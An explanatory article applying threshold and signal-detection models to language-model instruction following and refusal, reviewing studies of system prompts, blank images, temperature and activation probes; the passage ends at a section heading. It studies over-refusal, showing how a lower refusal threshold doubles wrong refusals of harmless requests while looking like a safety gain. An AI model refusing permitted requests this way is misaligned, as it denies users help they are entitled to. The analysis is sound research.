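# Graded Activation Models of Instruction Following and Refusal in Language Models

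## Instruction following as a decision with a threshold

Graded activation models explain why a language model follows an instruction on one occasion but not the next. In these accounts, the language model registers an instruction more or less strongly and follows it when the strength passes a threshold. Likewise, a request gives the language model more or less reason to refuse, and past some point it refuses. The main alternative is the simpler view that the language model either has adopted the instruction as its goal or has not, with no degrees in between to measure.

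A developer at a small online shop might use a model to turn customers' messages into database records, with a standing instruction to answer only in JSON, a text format with labelled fields that other programs can read. When a customer writes "I'd like two blue mugs, please", the model replies with a valid record, as it does for most messages. But when a customer writes "Could you go over what I've ordered so far?", the model puts a friendly sentence before the record, and the database rejects the whole reply.

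Such lapses are common. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Extract and Translate Medical Information* (2026) describes one model that occasionally wrapped its JSON in a stray formatting tag, and others that spoiled the output by adding "helpful" text. The developer could enforce the format with grammar-constrained decoding, which, according to *The Format Tax* (2026), makes the output valid by construction. That would fix the database, but it wouldn't explain why a model given only the instruction follows it nineteen times and fails the twentieth.

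### What happens inside the model

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given the tokens so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in their textbook, *Speech and Language Processing*, that developers get a text predictor to follow instructions by continuing its training on instructions paired with suitable responses (instruction tuning). After this training, when a prompt contains an instruction, the model is likely to produce text that follows it. The shop's standing instruction would be in the system prompt, which the software places before the customer's text without displaying it.

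A language model turns incoming text into outgoing probabilities through a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers for each token and computes a new list from it, and these lists are the model's activations. As Jurafsky and Martin point out, a prompt changes only the context and the activations, not the weights, which are the numbers set by training. So if the mug order reliably gets clean JSON and the other message reliably does not, the difference has to show up somewhere in the activations.

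A list of several thousand numbers is also a point in a space of several thousand dimensions. A direction is a line through that space along which some property varies, such as the tone of a text or the model's readiness to refuse. To find how far an activation lies along a direction, one multiplies each of its numbers by the matching number of the direction and adds up the products. This gives the single number that a graded account requires. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) points to a large body of evidence that models represent features linearly in this way.

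Researchers usually find such directions with a probe, a simple classifier. They collect activations from runs in which the model followed an instruction and runs in which it did not, then fit the direction that best separates the two sets. The technique comes from linguistics-minded work of the 2010s, which tested whether properties such as syntactic category or sentence length could be predicted from a layer's activations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace this history in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, and caution that care is needed in drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information in a network. A probe may detect information that the model never uses.

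Researchers usually test whether a direction carries a cause of a behaviour by steering. They add a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs and observe whether the behaviour changes. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes steering as a test that separates mechanism from correlation, but a fragile one, because the effect depends heavily on the layer, the steering strength, the prompts and the model's architecture.

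The last step, from activations to text, matters more than it may seem. The final layer gives every possible token a score, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Before that the software divides the scores by a setting called the temperature, T. Suppose only two openings are in play, a curly bracket (which starts the JSON) and the word "Sure" (which starts a chat). Then

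log-odds of the bracket = (score of the bracket − score of "Sure") / T

where the log-odds are the logarithm of one probability divided by the other. With a score gap of 2, the bracket comes out 88% of the time at a temperature of 1, about 98% at 0.5 and 73% at 2. In general, a temperature below 1 moves probability to the likelier tokens and one above 1 moves it to the rarer ones, as the lecture notes of Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues (2024), in *Text Generation*, put it. Greedy decoding, the limit at temperature zero, always takes the top token. One and the same internal state can therefore produce quite different follow rates, and a follow rate means little unless one knows the temperature behind it.

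### Four outcomes, and the matter of ability

The shop's model either follows its instruction or ignores it. Ignoring is silent: the reply goes ahead as if the instruction were not there. Refusing is open, since the model declines and usually gives a reason. A refusal is right when the request is one the model ought to turn down, such as a recipe for a nerve agent, and wrong when the request is harmless, such as a question about how to kill a stalled computer process. (Following can be wrong too, if the instruction was harmful.)

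Wrong refusals show that a stronger tendency to refuse is not always better. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes capabilities, of which more always helps, from propensities, of which a model can have too little or too much. Refusal is a propensity. A wrong refusal has at least two possible sources, which *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes in terms from signal detection theory. The model may fail to distinguish requests it should refuse from those it should follow (low sensitivity), or it may distinguish them and still be too reluctant to act (a badly placed criterion).

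All of this assumes that the model could have done what the instruction asked. A model that cannot close brackets correctly will fail to produce valid JSON however well it has registered the request, and counting that failure as disobedience would confuse capability with compliance. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that consistent failure may reflect a limit of capability rather than the absence of a goal.

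One remedy is to count only the items on which the ability is already on display. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, give a model an ordinary task, say a sum, and then the same sum with the instruction to return twice the answer. Their failure rate is

P(original answer under the odd instruction | correct answer under the normal one).

Cases where the model gets the sum wrong are excluded from the count, which leaves those where it knew the answer and gave it despite the instruction. This remedy is good but imperfect, because a model that can add might still be unable to double. The corresponding check for the shop would be to request the same record in the plainest possible wording. If the model then returns clean JSON, its lapse on the chattier message was a failure to follow the instruction.

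### The graded account

The graded account comes down to four premises:

1. Some quantity inside the model measures how strongly it has registered an instruction, or a reason to refuse.
2. The chance of the response (obeying, or refusing) rises with that quantity.
3. A threshold turns the quantity into an act.
4. The same quantity works across different instructions.

The second and third seem to pull against each other. If there is a sharp threshold, why would the chance rise gradually? The answer is noise. Call the measured evidence x and the threshold k, and suppose that the model responds when x plus some random disturbance exceeds k. For a disturbance of a common bell-like shape, the chance of following is then

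P(follow) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(x − k)))

This is an S-shaped curve that passes through 50% where x equals k. The number a sets its steepness. With a = 1, evidence one unit above the threshold gives a follow rate of 73%, and two units above gives 88%. Psychometricians have long used this curve for exams, where x is the candidate's ability and k is the question's difficulty. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues note that the curve becomes a step as a grows without limit, so a steep graded system can look very much like a switch.

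In a language model, the noise comes from sampling at a temperature above zero and from everything about a prompt that affects the reply but is not included in x. Greedy decoding removes the first source, so "the chance of following" then means the share of phrasings on which the model follows. The formula also treats x as fixed at one moment, whereas drift-diffusion models let the evidence build up over time.

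Each premise could turn out false. The first fails if no reading of the activations, taken before the reply begins, separates strongly registered instructions from weakly registered ones. It also fails if the reading tracks something else, such as prompt length, so that steering along the direction does not change behaviour. Researchers must not infer x from whether the model obeyed, because that would make the premise true by definition and therefore useless.

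The second premise is false if, as x increases, the follow rate stays flat or rises and then falls. This is the easiest of the four premises to test if x can be measured well.

The third premise is partly true by arithmetic. Under greedy decoding, the software writes whichever token has the higher score, so every step has a threshold at a score gap of zero, whatever sort of model produced the scores. The premise also claims that the internal quantity x, well before the output scores, has a threshold below which the model lapses and above which it follows the instruction. Replies that gradually became more like JSON as x rose, with a bracket here and a field there, would count against this claim. So would a threshold that had to move with every new prompt to fit the data, because a threshold that can be set anywhere is compatible with any result.

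The fourth premise, that different kinds of instruction share one general quantity of "having registered an instruction", is the theory's most ambitious. If a probe trained on JSON instructions did no better than chance at predicting whether the model would keep to a word limit or reply in French when told to, that would be evidence against the premise. It would not be conclusive, since the probe's training might have covered too few kinds of instruction. Even if the premise were false, each instruction might still have its own quantity and threshold. The premise does not require following and refusing to share one quantity, and they may well have separate ones.

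### The all-or-nothing account

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe goals as representations that direct behaviour towards whatever makes success more likely, and that combine freely with knowledge about the world. If the shop's model has the goal of producing a readable record, it will also handle a quotation mark inside a customer's surname and put an apology into a field instead of above the opening bracket, though the developer mentioned neither. The rival, all-or-nothing account has an advantage here because it explains why these behaviours occur together: they serve the same goal. A measure of how strongly the model registered "answer only in JSON" does not explain this by itself.

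It then adds that having a goal is a yes-or-no matter. There is precedent for this. In classical planning, an early branch of AI, a goal typically amounts to a condition on the state of the world, which either holds or does not. Abel and Ho list plenty of other ways to represent goals, numerical rewards among them, so the yes-or-no reading is a substantive claim and does not follow from the word "goal". (Philosophers have their own dispute over whether a person can intend something by degrees.)

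If the model either has the goal or lacks it, with nothing in between, lapses need another explanation, and there are two under this account. One is lack of ability, as above. The other is that the model switched to a different state on the chatty message, perhaps one in which it treated the customer as somebody to talk to and the record as an afterthought. Such switching is not hard to formalise. *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (2025) models a language model's reasoning as smooth movement within distinct regimes, with jumps between them. Psychologists have a simpler discrete-state model, in which a decider either detects something or fails to detect it and guesses.

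This account has more trouble explaining why a model would reach the right decision but not carry it out. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) distinguishes these failures from those in which the model's written reasoning misses an instruction or misjudges which of two conflicting instructions takes precedence. If the reasoning settles on JSON but the reply is conversational text, the model seems to have had the goal and lost it within a few lines. A defender of the account can call this a late switch between states, but a switch that can happen at any moment for any reason explains as little as a threshold that can sit anywhere. The account is useful only if it specifies in advance how many states there are and what moves the model between them.

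### What each account predicts

Suppose the developer strengthens the JSON instruction in five steps and tests each version on twenty phrasings of the same customer request, running each phrasing many times at a fixed temperature. The figures below are hypothetical. In the graded account, the evidence equals the instruction strength, the threshold is 3 and the slope is 1. In the all-or-nothing account, a model with the goal produces JSON 98% of the time, and a model without it does so 2% of the time by chance.

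| Strength of the instruction | Graded | All-or-nothing, same switch point for every phrasing | All-or-nothing, switch point differs by phrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: mentioned in passing | 12% | 2% | 12% |
| 2: asked plainly | 27% | 2% | 26% |
| 3: "you must" | 50% | 98% | 50% |
| 4: repeated | 73% | 98% | 74% |
| 5: repeated, with a warning | 88% | 98% | 88% |

The rates rise gradually in the first column and jump in the second. In the last column, the model adopts the goal on 2 of the 20 phrasings at the lowest strength, then on 5, 10, 15 and 18 as strength increases, so the average climbs just as it does under the graded account. A smooth average therefore does not support the claim that evidence inside the model is graded.

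Breaking the average down by phrasing helps distinguish the two accounts. At strength 3, this simple version of the graded account puts every phrasing near 50%, whereas the switching account puts ten phrasings at 98% and ten at 2%. Lack of ability would instead cap the rate. If a fifth of the records had a structure that the model could not write, the 88% in the bottom row would drop to about 70%, and no amount of warning would lift the rate above 80%.

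Even the breakdown by phrasing can mislead. A graded system would also show some phrasings near 98% and others near 2% if its curve were steep and the phrasings registered at slightly different strengths. And under the all-or-nothing account, each phrasing would also hover around 50% if the model switched between runs as well as between phrasings. Follow rates can't separate the two accounts in these cases, so the test has to use activations. With the wording held at strength 3, the internal evidence should lie close to the threshold on run after run if the simple graded account is right. If the all-or-nothing account is right, the evidence should form two separate clusters, one for runs with the goal and one for runs without it, with very little in between.

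## Separating discrimination from willingness to refuse

Refusal has one advantage over JSON formatting for testing a graded account: people can sort the requests beforehand into those a model ought to refuse and those it ought to answer. A test then gives two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. (The names are left over from perception experiments, in which a listener had to say whether a tone had sounded.)

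A higher hit rate may come from better discrimination or from refusing more of everything. The same ambiguity arises when a jury convicts more of the guilty. Research on jury instructions, which Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) review in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, found that the definition of "reasonable doubt" affected how willing jurors were to convict, but not how well they told the guilty from the innocent. Signal detection theory separates these two effects using only the hit rate (H) and the false-alarm rate (F).

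### Two bell curves and a cut-off

The standard textbook on signal detection theory is Green and Swets's *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* (1966). We can apply the theory to refusal using the evidence x and threshold k from the graded account, except that x is now evidence for refusing. Harmful requests produce more of this evidence on average than harmless ones, but the amount varies within both groups. A harmful request in innocent wording may produce little, and a harmless question about killing a stalled process may produce a lot.

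Suppose that the values of x for harmless requests form a bell curve (a normal distribution) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The values for harmful requests form a second bell curve of the same width, with its mean at d'. The model refuses whenever x exceeds k. The two rates are then the parts of the two curves that lie above k:

F = Φ(−k)

H = Φ(d' − k)

where Φ(a) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a. The function z reverses this and turns a share back into a position on the curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(97.7%) is about 2. Applying z to both lines gives z(F) = −k and z(H) = d' − k. Subtracting the first from the second removes the threshold:

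d' = z(H) − z(F)

This is the sensitivity, the distance between the two curves in units of their width. The curves cross halfway between their means, at d'/2, where a given x is equally likely to have come from either kind of request. The criterion c is the distance from that point to the threshold, k − d'/2, and adding the two lines instead of subtracting them gives

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

When c = 0, the model's threshold is at the crossing point. The model refuses more readily when c is negative and less readily when c is positive.

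Here are three hypothetical models. The last column is ordinary accuracy on a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests.

| Model | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | d' | c | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 20% | 2.12 | −0.22 | 85% |
| B | 97% | 40% | 2.13 | −0.81 | 78.5% |
| C | 97% | 20% | 2.72 | −0.52 | 88.5% |

Model B is no better than model A at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. It complies with 3% of harmful requests, compared with 10% for A, because its threshold for refusing is lower, which also makes it wrongly refuse twice as many harmless requests. Its developer might well report the drop from 10% to 3% as a safety improvement. Accuracy is misleading in the other direction, because it makes B look worse than A at distinguishing the two kinds of request. Only model C distinguishes them better, as its curves lie further apart.

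### Rates of 0 and 1, and curves of unequal width

Both formulas break down at the extremes. A model that refuses every harmful request in a test has H = 1, and z(1) is infinite. The usual repair, the log-linear correction, adds half a refusal to each count and one request to each total:

H = (harmful requests refused + 0.5) / (harmful requests + 1)

F = (harmless requests refused + 0.5) / (harmless requests + 1)

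Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects*, used simulations to compare the log-linear rule with one that adjusts only the extreme rates, by 1/(2N) for a test of N requests. Stanislaw and Todorov conclude from this comparison that the log-linear rule works reasonably well and that the other rule may be less satisfactory.

The correction limits d' to a maximum that depends on the size of the test. A model that makes no mistakes scores 3.57 on a test of 8 harmful and 20 harmless requests, and 6.02 on a test of 600 harmful and 250 harmless requests. This matters when ranking models that took tests of different sizes.

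The assumption of equal widths is more troublesome. Stanislaw and Todorov call it "particularly suspect" and note that a single pair of rates isn't enough to check it. Calculating d' and the threshold uses both rates, which leaves no data for a test. Testing the assumption requires graded responses, such as confidence ratings, which show where H and F would fall at several thresholds. If the widths differ, moving the threshold alone changes d'. Suppose the harmful curve is 1.5 times as wide as the harmless one and its mean is 2 units higher. With the threshold 1 unit above the harmless mean, the model refuses 75% of harmful and 16% of harmless requests, and the formula gives a d' of 1.67. With the threshold at the harmless mean, it refuses 91% and 50%, and the formula gives 1.33. The lower d' would suggest that the model had become worse at telling the requests apart, though neither curve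 had moved.

### What a system prompt changes

An operator who finds a model too lax or too strict will usually start by rewriting the system prompt. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, measured what this achieves. They wrote eight families of system prompt, each of which gives priority to something different:

- answering directly
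- refusing unsafe requests
- asking for clarification
- relying on sufficient evidence
- obeying the higher-ranking instruction
- ignoring instructions inside quoted text
- giving safe partial help
- treating supplied text as material to classify or transform

Each family had prompts at three levels of clarity. A vague prompt only states the priority ("Be safety-first when responding"), an explicit one adds the conditions under which it applies, and the most detailed adds a fallback for other or unclear cases. Each level had three wordings, for a total of 72 prompts across all families.

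The experiment tested thirteen models and gave each one the same requests under every prompt, so a difference in results between prompts could not come from the requests. The ten models with public weights received 600 harmful and 250 harmless requests from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and XSTest, which contains both unsafe requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro received only 28 to 30 requests from XSTest because of the cost.

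Gupta and Tanwisuth computed d' and c for each of the 312 combinations of model, prompt family and clarity level, then used partial eta squared to measure how much of the variation in d' and c each factor explained. Partial eta squared is the variation a factor explains divided by the sum of that variation and the variation no factor explains. It ranges from 0, where the factor makes no difference, to 1.

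| Factor | Share explained in d' | Share explained in c |
|---|---|---|
| Which model | .914 | .942 |
| Prompt family | .080 | .286 |
| Clarity level | .014 | .188 |

How well refusals separate harmful from harmless requests depends far more on the model than on the prompt, which mostly changes how readily the model refuses. The average c was 0.30 under prompts that put refusing first and 0.55 under prompts that put answering first, and all 13 models had a lower c under the first kind. A model with a d' of 2.4 would refuse 82% of harmful requests and 7% of harmless ones at a c of 0.30, compared with 74% and 4% at 0.55.

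The prompts had some effect on d', which averaged 2.46 when answering came first and 2.25 when evidence did. This gap of 0.21 is close to the gap of 0.25 in c, but it reflects smaller changes in z(H) and z(F). Raising c by 0.25 lowers both by 0.25, whereas raising d' by 0.21 raises z(H) and lowers z(F) by only about 0.1 each. The prompts therefore shifted z(H) and z(F) in the same direction by more than twice as much as they shifted them in opposite directions. Most other differences in d' between families were too small to be clear, and their direction varied from model to model.

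Models refused more when prompts were clearer. The average c fell from 0.51 with vague prompts to 0.44 with explicit ones and 0.36 with a fallback, while d' stayed between 2.35 and 2.41. But the models may have been responding to mentions of refusing rather than to clarity. None of the vague prompts contains the word "refuse", while the fallback prompts in seven of the eight families tell the model to refuse or decline something.

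The three frontier models add little to the result. Only 8 of the 28 requests that all 13 models answered were harmful, so each of those 8 makes up an eighth of the hit rate. Gemini 3.1 Pro has the highest d' in the study, 4.08, but this shouldn't be compared with the 3.02 of Gemma-4-31B, which faced 850 requests. The main finding doesn't depend on the frontier models. Prompt family explained .360 of the variation in c and .063 of the variation in d' for the other ten models alone, and .215 and .060 for all 13 models on the same 28 requests.

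The judge is a bigger worry. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that was also one of the 13 under test, labelled the responses without seeing the requests. When a human rater labelled 105 responses from the frontier models, the final labels matched the rater's on 72 of them (68.6%). Most of the disagreements concerned partial help. The rater put 27 responses in this class, but the judge labelled 15 of them as plain compliance and 6 as refusals. Confusing partial help with compliance does no harm here, because the formulas count both as "not refused". The six false refusals do matter, though the judge recognised 18 of the 21 responses that the rater considered refusals.

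Counting every response except a refusal as an answer has its own drawback. When a model responds to a harmful request by asking what the request is for, the response is scored as a miss, and about a third of the responses in the wider study were such questions. A prompt that turned refusals into questions would therefore raise the criterion, c, without making the model more willing to help with harm. Even when the only answers are Yes and No, c reflects more than caution, since Dong and colleagues found that some models are biased toward the word "No".

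### What a blank image changes

A system prompt about safety has some bearing on refusal, but Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, tested the effect of adding an irrelevant plain white image to requests that never mention one. They used 17 open vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text. Five of the models have a reasoning mode that can be turned on or off, making 22 settings in total. The researchers tested each setting at temperature zero on 1,319 harmless requests that sound risky and 655 harmful ones, with and without the image.

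The criterion shifted clearly in 17 of the 22 settings, meaning that the 95% interval for the shift excluded zero. Ten settings became stricter and seven looser. In Qwen3-VL-2B, refusals of harmless requests rose from 40.0% to 74.1% and refusals of harmful ones from 90.1% to 96.8%, moving the criterion c from −0.52 to −1.25. In the looser settings, refusals of harmful requests fell by 4 to 32.5 percentage points. When Zhang and colleagues had a second model judge the same answers, 18 shifts were clear, and every shift that was clear under both judges had the same direction under both.

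The content of the image seems to matter little, since an everyday photograph moved the criterion about as far as the blank canvas in most settings. Length is a more serious rival explanation, because an image takes up hundreds or thousands of tokens. Filler text of the same length did not reproduce the shift in 11 of the 15 settings that allowed the comparison, but in the other four it moved the criterion about as far as the image or further. Zhang and colleagues do not know why some models become stricter and others looser.

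If the image only moves a threshold, refusals of harmful and harmless requests should rise or fall together. They did in all 14 settings where both rates changed clearly. But d' fell in eight settings and rose in three. It stayed the same, within the margin of error, in 11.

In Qwen3-VL-2B, d' fell by 0.34, from 1.53. The image made this model refuse more often and may also have made its refusals less discriminating, but unequal curve widths could account for the whole fall in d'. Between the two conditions, z(F) rose by 0.90 and z(H) by 0.56, as would happen if only the threshold moved and the harmful curve were 1.6 times as wide as the harmless one. In Pixtral-12B, the image probably did make refusals less discriminating. Its d' fell by 0.75, the largest drop in the study, as refusals of harmful requests halved from 48.2% to 23.8% while refusals of harmless ones stayed at about 4%. If the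 curves were equally wide, a threshold change large enough to halve harmful refusals would have cut harmless refusals to under 1%. Unequal widths could explain the result only if the harmless curve were many times wider than the harmful one.

### Did the threshold move, or the evidence?

To say that the image "moves the threshold" suggests that the evidence stayed where it was. Refusal rates cannot show this. Suppose instead that the image adds the same amount, s, to the evidence from every request, harmful or harmless, and leaves the threshold at k. The model then refuses when

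x + s > k

which is the same condition as

x > k − s

Raising the evidence for every request by s produces the same outcomes as lowering the threshold by s. H, F, d' and c are identical in the two cases, so testing more requests does not help tell them apart.

Researchers who study animals have the same difficulty. If a rat starts to choose "left" more often, the curve that relates its choices to the stimulus shifts sideways. *Rewarding animals based on their subjective percepts* explains that a single such curve cannot reveal whether the animal perceives the stimulus differently or decides differently. *How to reward animals based on their subjective percepts*, a preprint of the same work, says that behaviour in two experimental conditions is enough to tell these apart if one knows how the biases in the two conditions are related. It is hard to think of a relation one could assume for a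 language model with and without an image, which leaves the model's activations as the evidence to use.

Under greedy decoding, the final cut-off is always a score gap of zero, so only the evidence can change at the last step. A threshold can move only relative to an earlier quantity, such as a reading of how harmful the request is. The image shifts the evidence if it changes that quantity, and moves the threshold if it leaves the quantity unchanged but changes how the model responds to it.

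Zhang and colleagues ran four tests that bear on this. The simplest uses the order of the prompt. These models process text from left to right, so the activations at each token depend only on that token and those before it. In 19 of the 22 settings, the image came after the request, so the activations over the request were the same with and without the image. The criterion still shifted clearly in 14 of those 19, where the image cannot have altered how the model first processed the request, though the model may have reworked the result at later tokens.

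The second test left the image in the prompt but blocked later tokens from drawing on it. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the image had raised refusals from 46 to 82 out of 100 harmless requests, and the block lowered them to 55. Refusals moved back towards their text-only level in four of the five models tested, and the result for the fifth, Kimi-VL, was unclear. In MiMo-VL, one of the four, refusals rose past that level (42.6% of harmless requests without the image, 19.9% with it and 52.7% with the block), so the block or the displaced tokens must have some effect of their own. The test shows the route by which the image affects refusals, but not whether what the later tokens take from the image is evidence.

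The third test comes closest to separating the two possibilities. Using text-only requests, Zhang and colleagues found a direction in the activations at the last input token that separates the requests a model refuses from those it answers. They fitted the relation between a request's position along this direction and its chance of refusal. Then they measured the positions again with the image attached and used the fitted relation to predict the new refusals. If the image changes only the positions, the predictions should match the observed refusals. If it moves only the threshold for refusal, the positions stay the same and the relation should predict no change. The figures are in percentage points and cover harmless requests.

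| Model | Observed change in refusals | Change predicted from the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, "Clean" version | −16.6 | −13.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +27.6 | +15.4 |
| MiMo-VL | −23.7 | −50.8 |
| Kimi-VL | +19.0 | −2.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5, "Mixed" version | +15.2 | −0.2 |

A shift in the evidence accounts for most of the effect in the Clean version of LLaVA and a little over half of it in Qwen3-VL-8B. In Kimi-VL and the Mixed version of LLaVA, refusals change without a shift in the evidence. This could mean that the threshold moved, or that the image acted along some other direction that this measurement misses. MiMo-VL fits neither pattern well, since the shift in its evidence predicts twice the drop that occurred. So the same change in behaviour seems to have different causes in different models, and even in the two versions of LLaVA.

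The fourth test, run only in Qwen3-VL-8B, changed the activations instead of reading them. Zhang and colleagues took the average change that the image makes at the last input token and added it to requests without an image. Refusals rose from 44 to 65 out of 100, while adding a random change of the same size resulted in 39. Subtracting the image's average change from requests with an image lowered refusals from 81 to 64. About half of the image's effect therefore passes through this one place, which agrees with the 56% that the prediction test attributed to the evidence in the same model.

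None of this settles whether the image changes the model's estimate of how harmful a request is, and Zhang and colleagues make no claim about it. Earlier work on text models found a harmfulness signal at the end of the request and a separate refusal signal at the end of the whole input. Because of the order of the tokens, an image that comes after the request cannot affect that harmfulness signal, so the threshold must have moved relative to it. But a model could form a second estimate of harm at later tokens, and testing this would require looking for a harmfulness signal there too.

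### Where the noise comes from

The bell curves have a width because the evidence varies. In people, as Stanislaw and Todorov describe, it varies because items differ (some faces in a memory test are more familiar than others) and because attention and the nervous system fluctuate even when the item is the same. Greedy decoding removes nearly all of a model's variation on the same item, though repeated runs still differ slightly. Qwen3-VL-8B refused 46 of the 100 harmless text-only requests in one of Zhang and colleagues' runs and 44 in another, a difference much smaller than the shifts they report.

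What remains is the difference between requests and between ways of wording them. Each request, in a given wording, has a practically fixed amount of evidence, and the bell curve is the spread of those amounts over the test. If the different sources of variation are independent, then

d' = (mean for harmful − mean for harmless) / √(variance between requests + variance between wordings + variance from sampling)

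and at temperature zero the last term all but disappears.

d' therefore describes a model and a test together. Replacing easy harmless requests with ones that merely sound dangerous will lower d' even if the model stays the same. Gupta and Tanwisuth found that their absolute values of d' changed when they restricted the set of requests, which is a second reason, besides the ceiling, not to rank models across different tests. It also follows that the curves need not be bell-shaped. In the nervous system, many small disturbances add up, and such sums tend towards a normal distribution. But people choose a benchmark's requests, and a mix of blatant and borderline ones could easily give a curve with two humps.

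Separating the first two terms requires several wordings of each request. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026), which applies the same formulas to models' predictions of their own refusals, uses 300 requests expanded to 900 by paraphrasing. On a graded account, requests whose outcome varies across paraphrases should have evidence near the threshold, and their outcomes should also be the first to change when something shifts the criterion. The blocking test results hint at this. The block reversed 27 of the 37 refusals of harmless requests that Qwen3-VL-8B refused only because of the image, but only 3 of the 45 that it refused with or without the image.

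### Temperature as noise

Sampling adds back the missing kind of noise. When a model chooses between two options, sampling from the softmax at temperature T gives exactly the same probabilities as adding random noise, with a standard deviation of about 1.8T, to the score gap and picking whichever option is then ahead. On this reading, a higher temperature widens both curves, which shrinks d' and c by the same factor. The cut-off stays at zero, so the model is no more or less willing to refuse.

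Model A from the first table refuses 90% of harmful and 20% of harmless requests. Suppose that these rates are for temperature zero, that the first token determines whether the model refuses, and that its score gaps have a standard deviation of 2 within each kind of request. At a temperature of 1, it would refuse about 83% of harmful and 27% of harmless requests, and its d' would drop from 2.12 to 1.57. Hits go down while false alarms go up, which moving a threshold cannot cause.

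In perception experiments, paying people more for hits or fining them for false alarms shifts their criterion but not their sensitivity. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) preregistered the hypothesis that temperature does the same to a language model, and tested it on factual questions, not refusals. Three small models (Llama-3-8B with and without instruction tuning, and Mistral-7B) each answered 8,000 questions at seven temperatures from 0.1 to 2.0, for 168,000 trials in total. Cacioli treated correct answers as signal and wrong answers as noise, and used the average log-probability per token that the model assigned to its own answer as the evidence.

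The hypothesis failed because both the criterion and sensitivity rose with temperature. The criterion rose from about −2.9 to as high as −1.4. Cacioli measured sensitivity mainly by the area under the curve that plots H against F, which equals the chance that a random correct answer has a higher log-probability than a random wrong one. This area increased by 0.07 to 0.15. Yet the models answered fewer questions correctly at higher temperatures. On one set of questions, the untuned Llama's accuracy fell from 59.2% at the lowest temperature to 33.6% at the highest.

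Sensitivity could rise while accuracy fell because temperature changes the answer itself. A person in a perception experiment hears the same tone whatever the payment, but a model at a higher temperature writes a different answer, and the log-probability is that of the answer it wrote. Higher temperatures spread the log-probabilities out and so separated right answers from wrong ones more widely, probably because the model gave many of the additional wrong answers a low probability. This is consistent with the example of model A, where the evidence exists before sampling and the noise is added to it, whereas Cacioli's evidence is the log-probability of the sampled answer.

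Cacioli could also check the assumption of equal widths, because log-probabilities allow any number of thresholds. The assumption failed in all 42 combinations of model, question set and temperature. The curve for correct answers was always wider, and the ratio of the narrower width to the wider was mostly between 0.52 and 0.84. The ratio that would explain away the fall of d' in Qwen3-VL-2B, 0.63, is within that range. Cacioli studied factual recall rather than refusal and tested no vision-language models, but a ratio of that size is plausible.

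Cacioli's results on system prompts seem to conflict with Gupta and Tanwisuth's because the two studies measure different criteria. In Cacioli's study, prompts that urged the models to be bold or cautious produced no graded shift of the criterion. The cautious prompt made the two tuned models decline 8% to 11% of the questions, moved c by at most 0.11 and lowered sensitivity by 0.11 to 0.25. Cacioli calculates the criterion from cut-offs that the analyst places on the log-probabilities of answers, and there is no particular reason to expect a prompt that calls for caution to change those probabilities. Gupta and Tanwisuth's criterion is based on whether the model refuses, which a prompt can address directly.

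## Predicting from activations whether an instruction will be followed

Refusal rates cannot show whether an image changed a model's evidence or moved its threshold, and follow rates have the same limit. Activations may show more, but the studies that read them support three different claims, which are easy to run together. For the shop's instruction to answer only in JSON, the claims are:

- Representation: the activations carry the information that the prompt asks for JSON.
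- Prediction: the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything, show better than chance whether the reply will be clean JSON.
- Tracking: the stronger the reading, the more often the model complies, so that a prompt with a middling reading gets clean JSON on about half its runs.

Only tracking is equivalent to the graded account, because a model that either had the goal or lacked it would also represent the instruction, and a probe could predict its replies by detecting which state it was in.

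### Recovering instructions from activations

There is strong evidence that a model's activations represent the instructions in its prompt. *PRISM* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) trained an interpreter that turns these activations into a bulleted list of the instructions. The interpreter reuses the weights of the model under study, Qwen3.5-9B, with a small set of added trainable parameters. Its input is not text but one layer's activations over the last 128 tokens of a reply. It first learned to reproduce known lists. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for covering instructions and penalised it for inventing them, based on a separate model's judgments of its lists.

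On 1,000 test prompts of kinds it had not been trained on, the interpreter recovered 76.7% of the instructions on average, and 2.0% of the items it listed were unfounded. It recovered 97.7% of the instructions in ordinary single-task requests and 76.1% in prompts that constrained role, style or format. GPT-5.5, which was given the text of the reply but no activations, recovered 59.0%.

Much of the information comes from the reply itself, since a reply in JSON is good evidence that someone asked for JSON. When Gressel and colleagues kept the reply fixed but prevented its tokens from using information from the prompt, coverage fell to 53.8%.

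But a model can represent an instruction without following it. Qwen3.5-9B complied with none of the 1,500 harmful or deceptive requests in one set and 9 of the 300 in another, yet the interpreter recovered 61.5% and 87.1% of the objectionable instructions, respectively. The interpreter was trained and scored on lists of what each prompt asked for, not what the model then did. The shop's developer could use such a tool to check that the model had registered the JSON instruction, but not to predict which replies would break the database.

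### Reading the outcome before the reply

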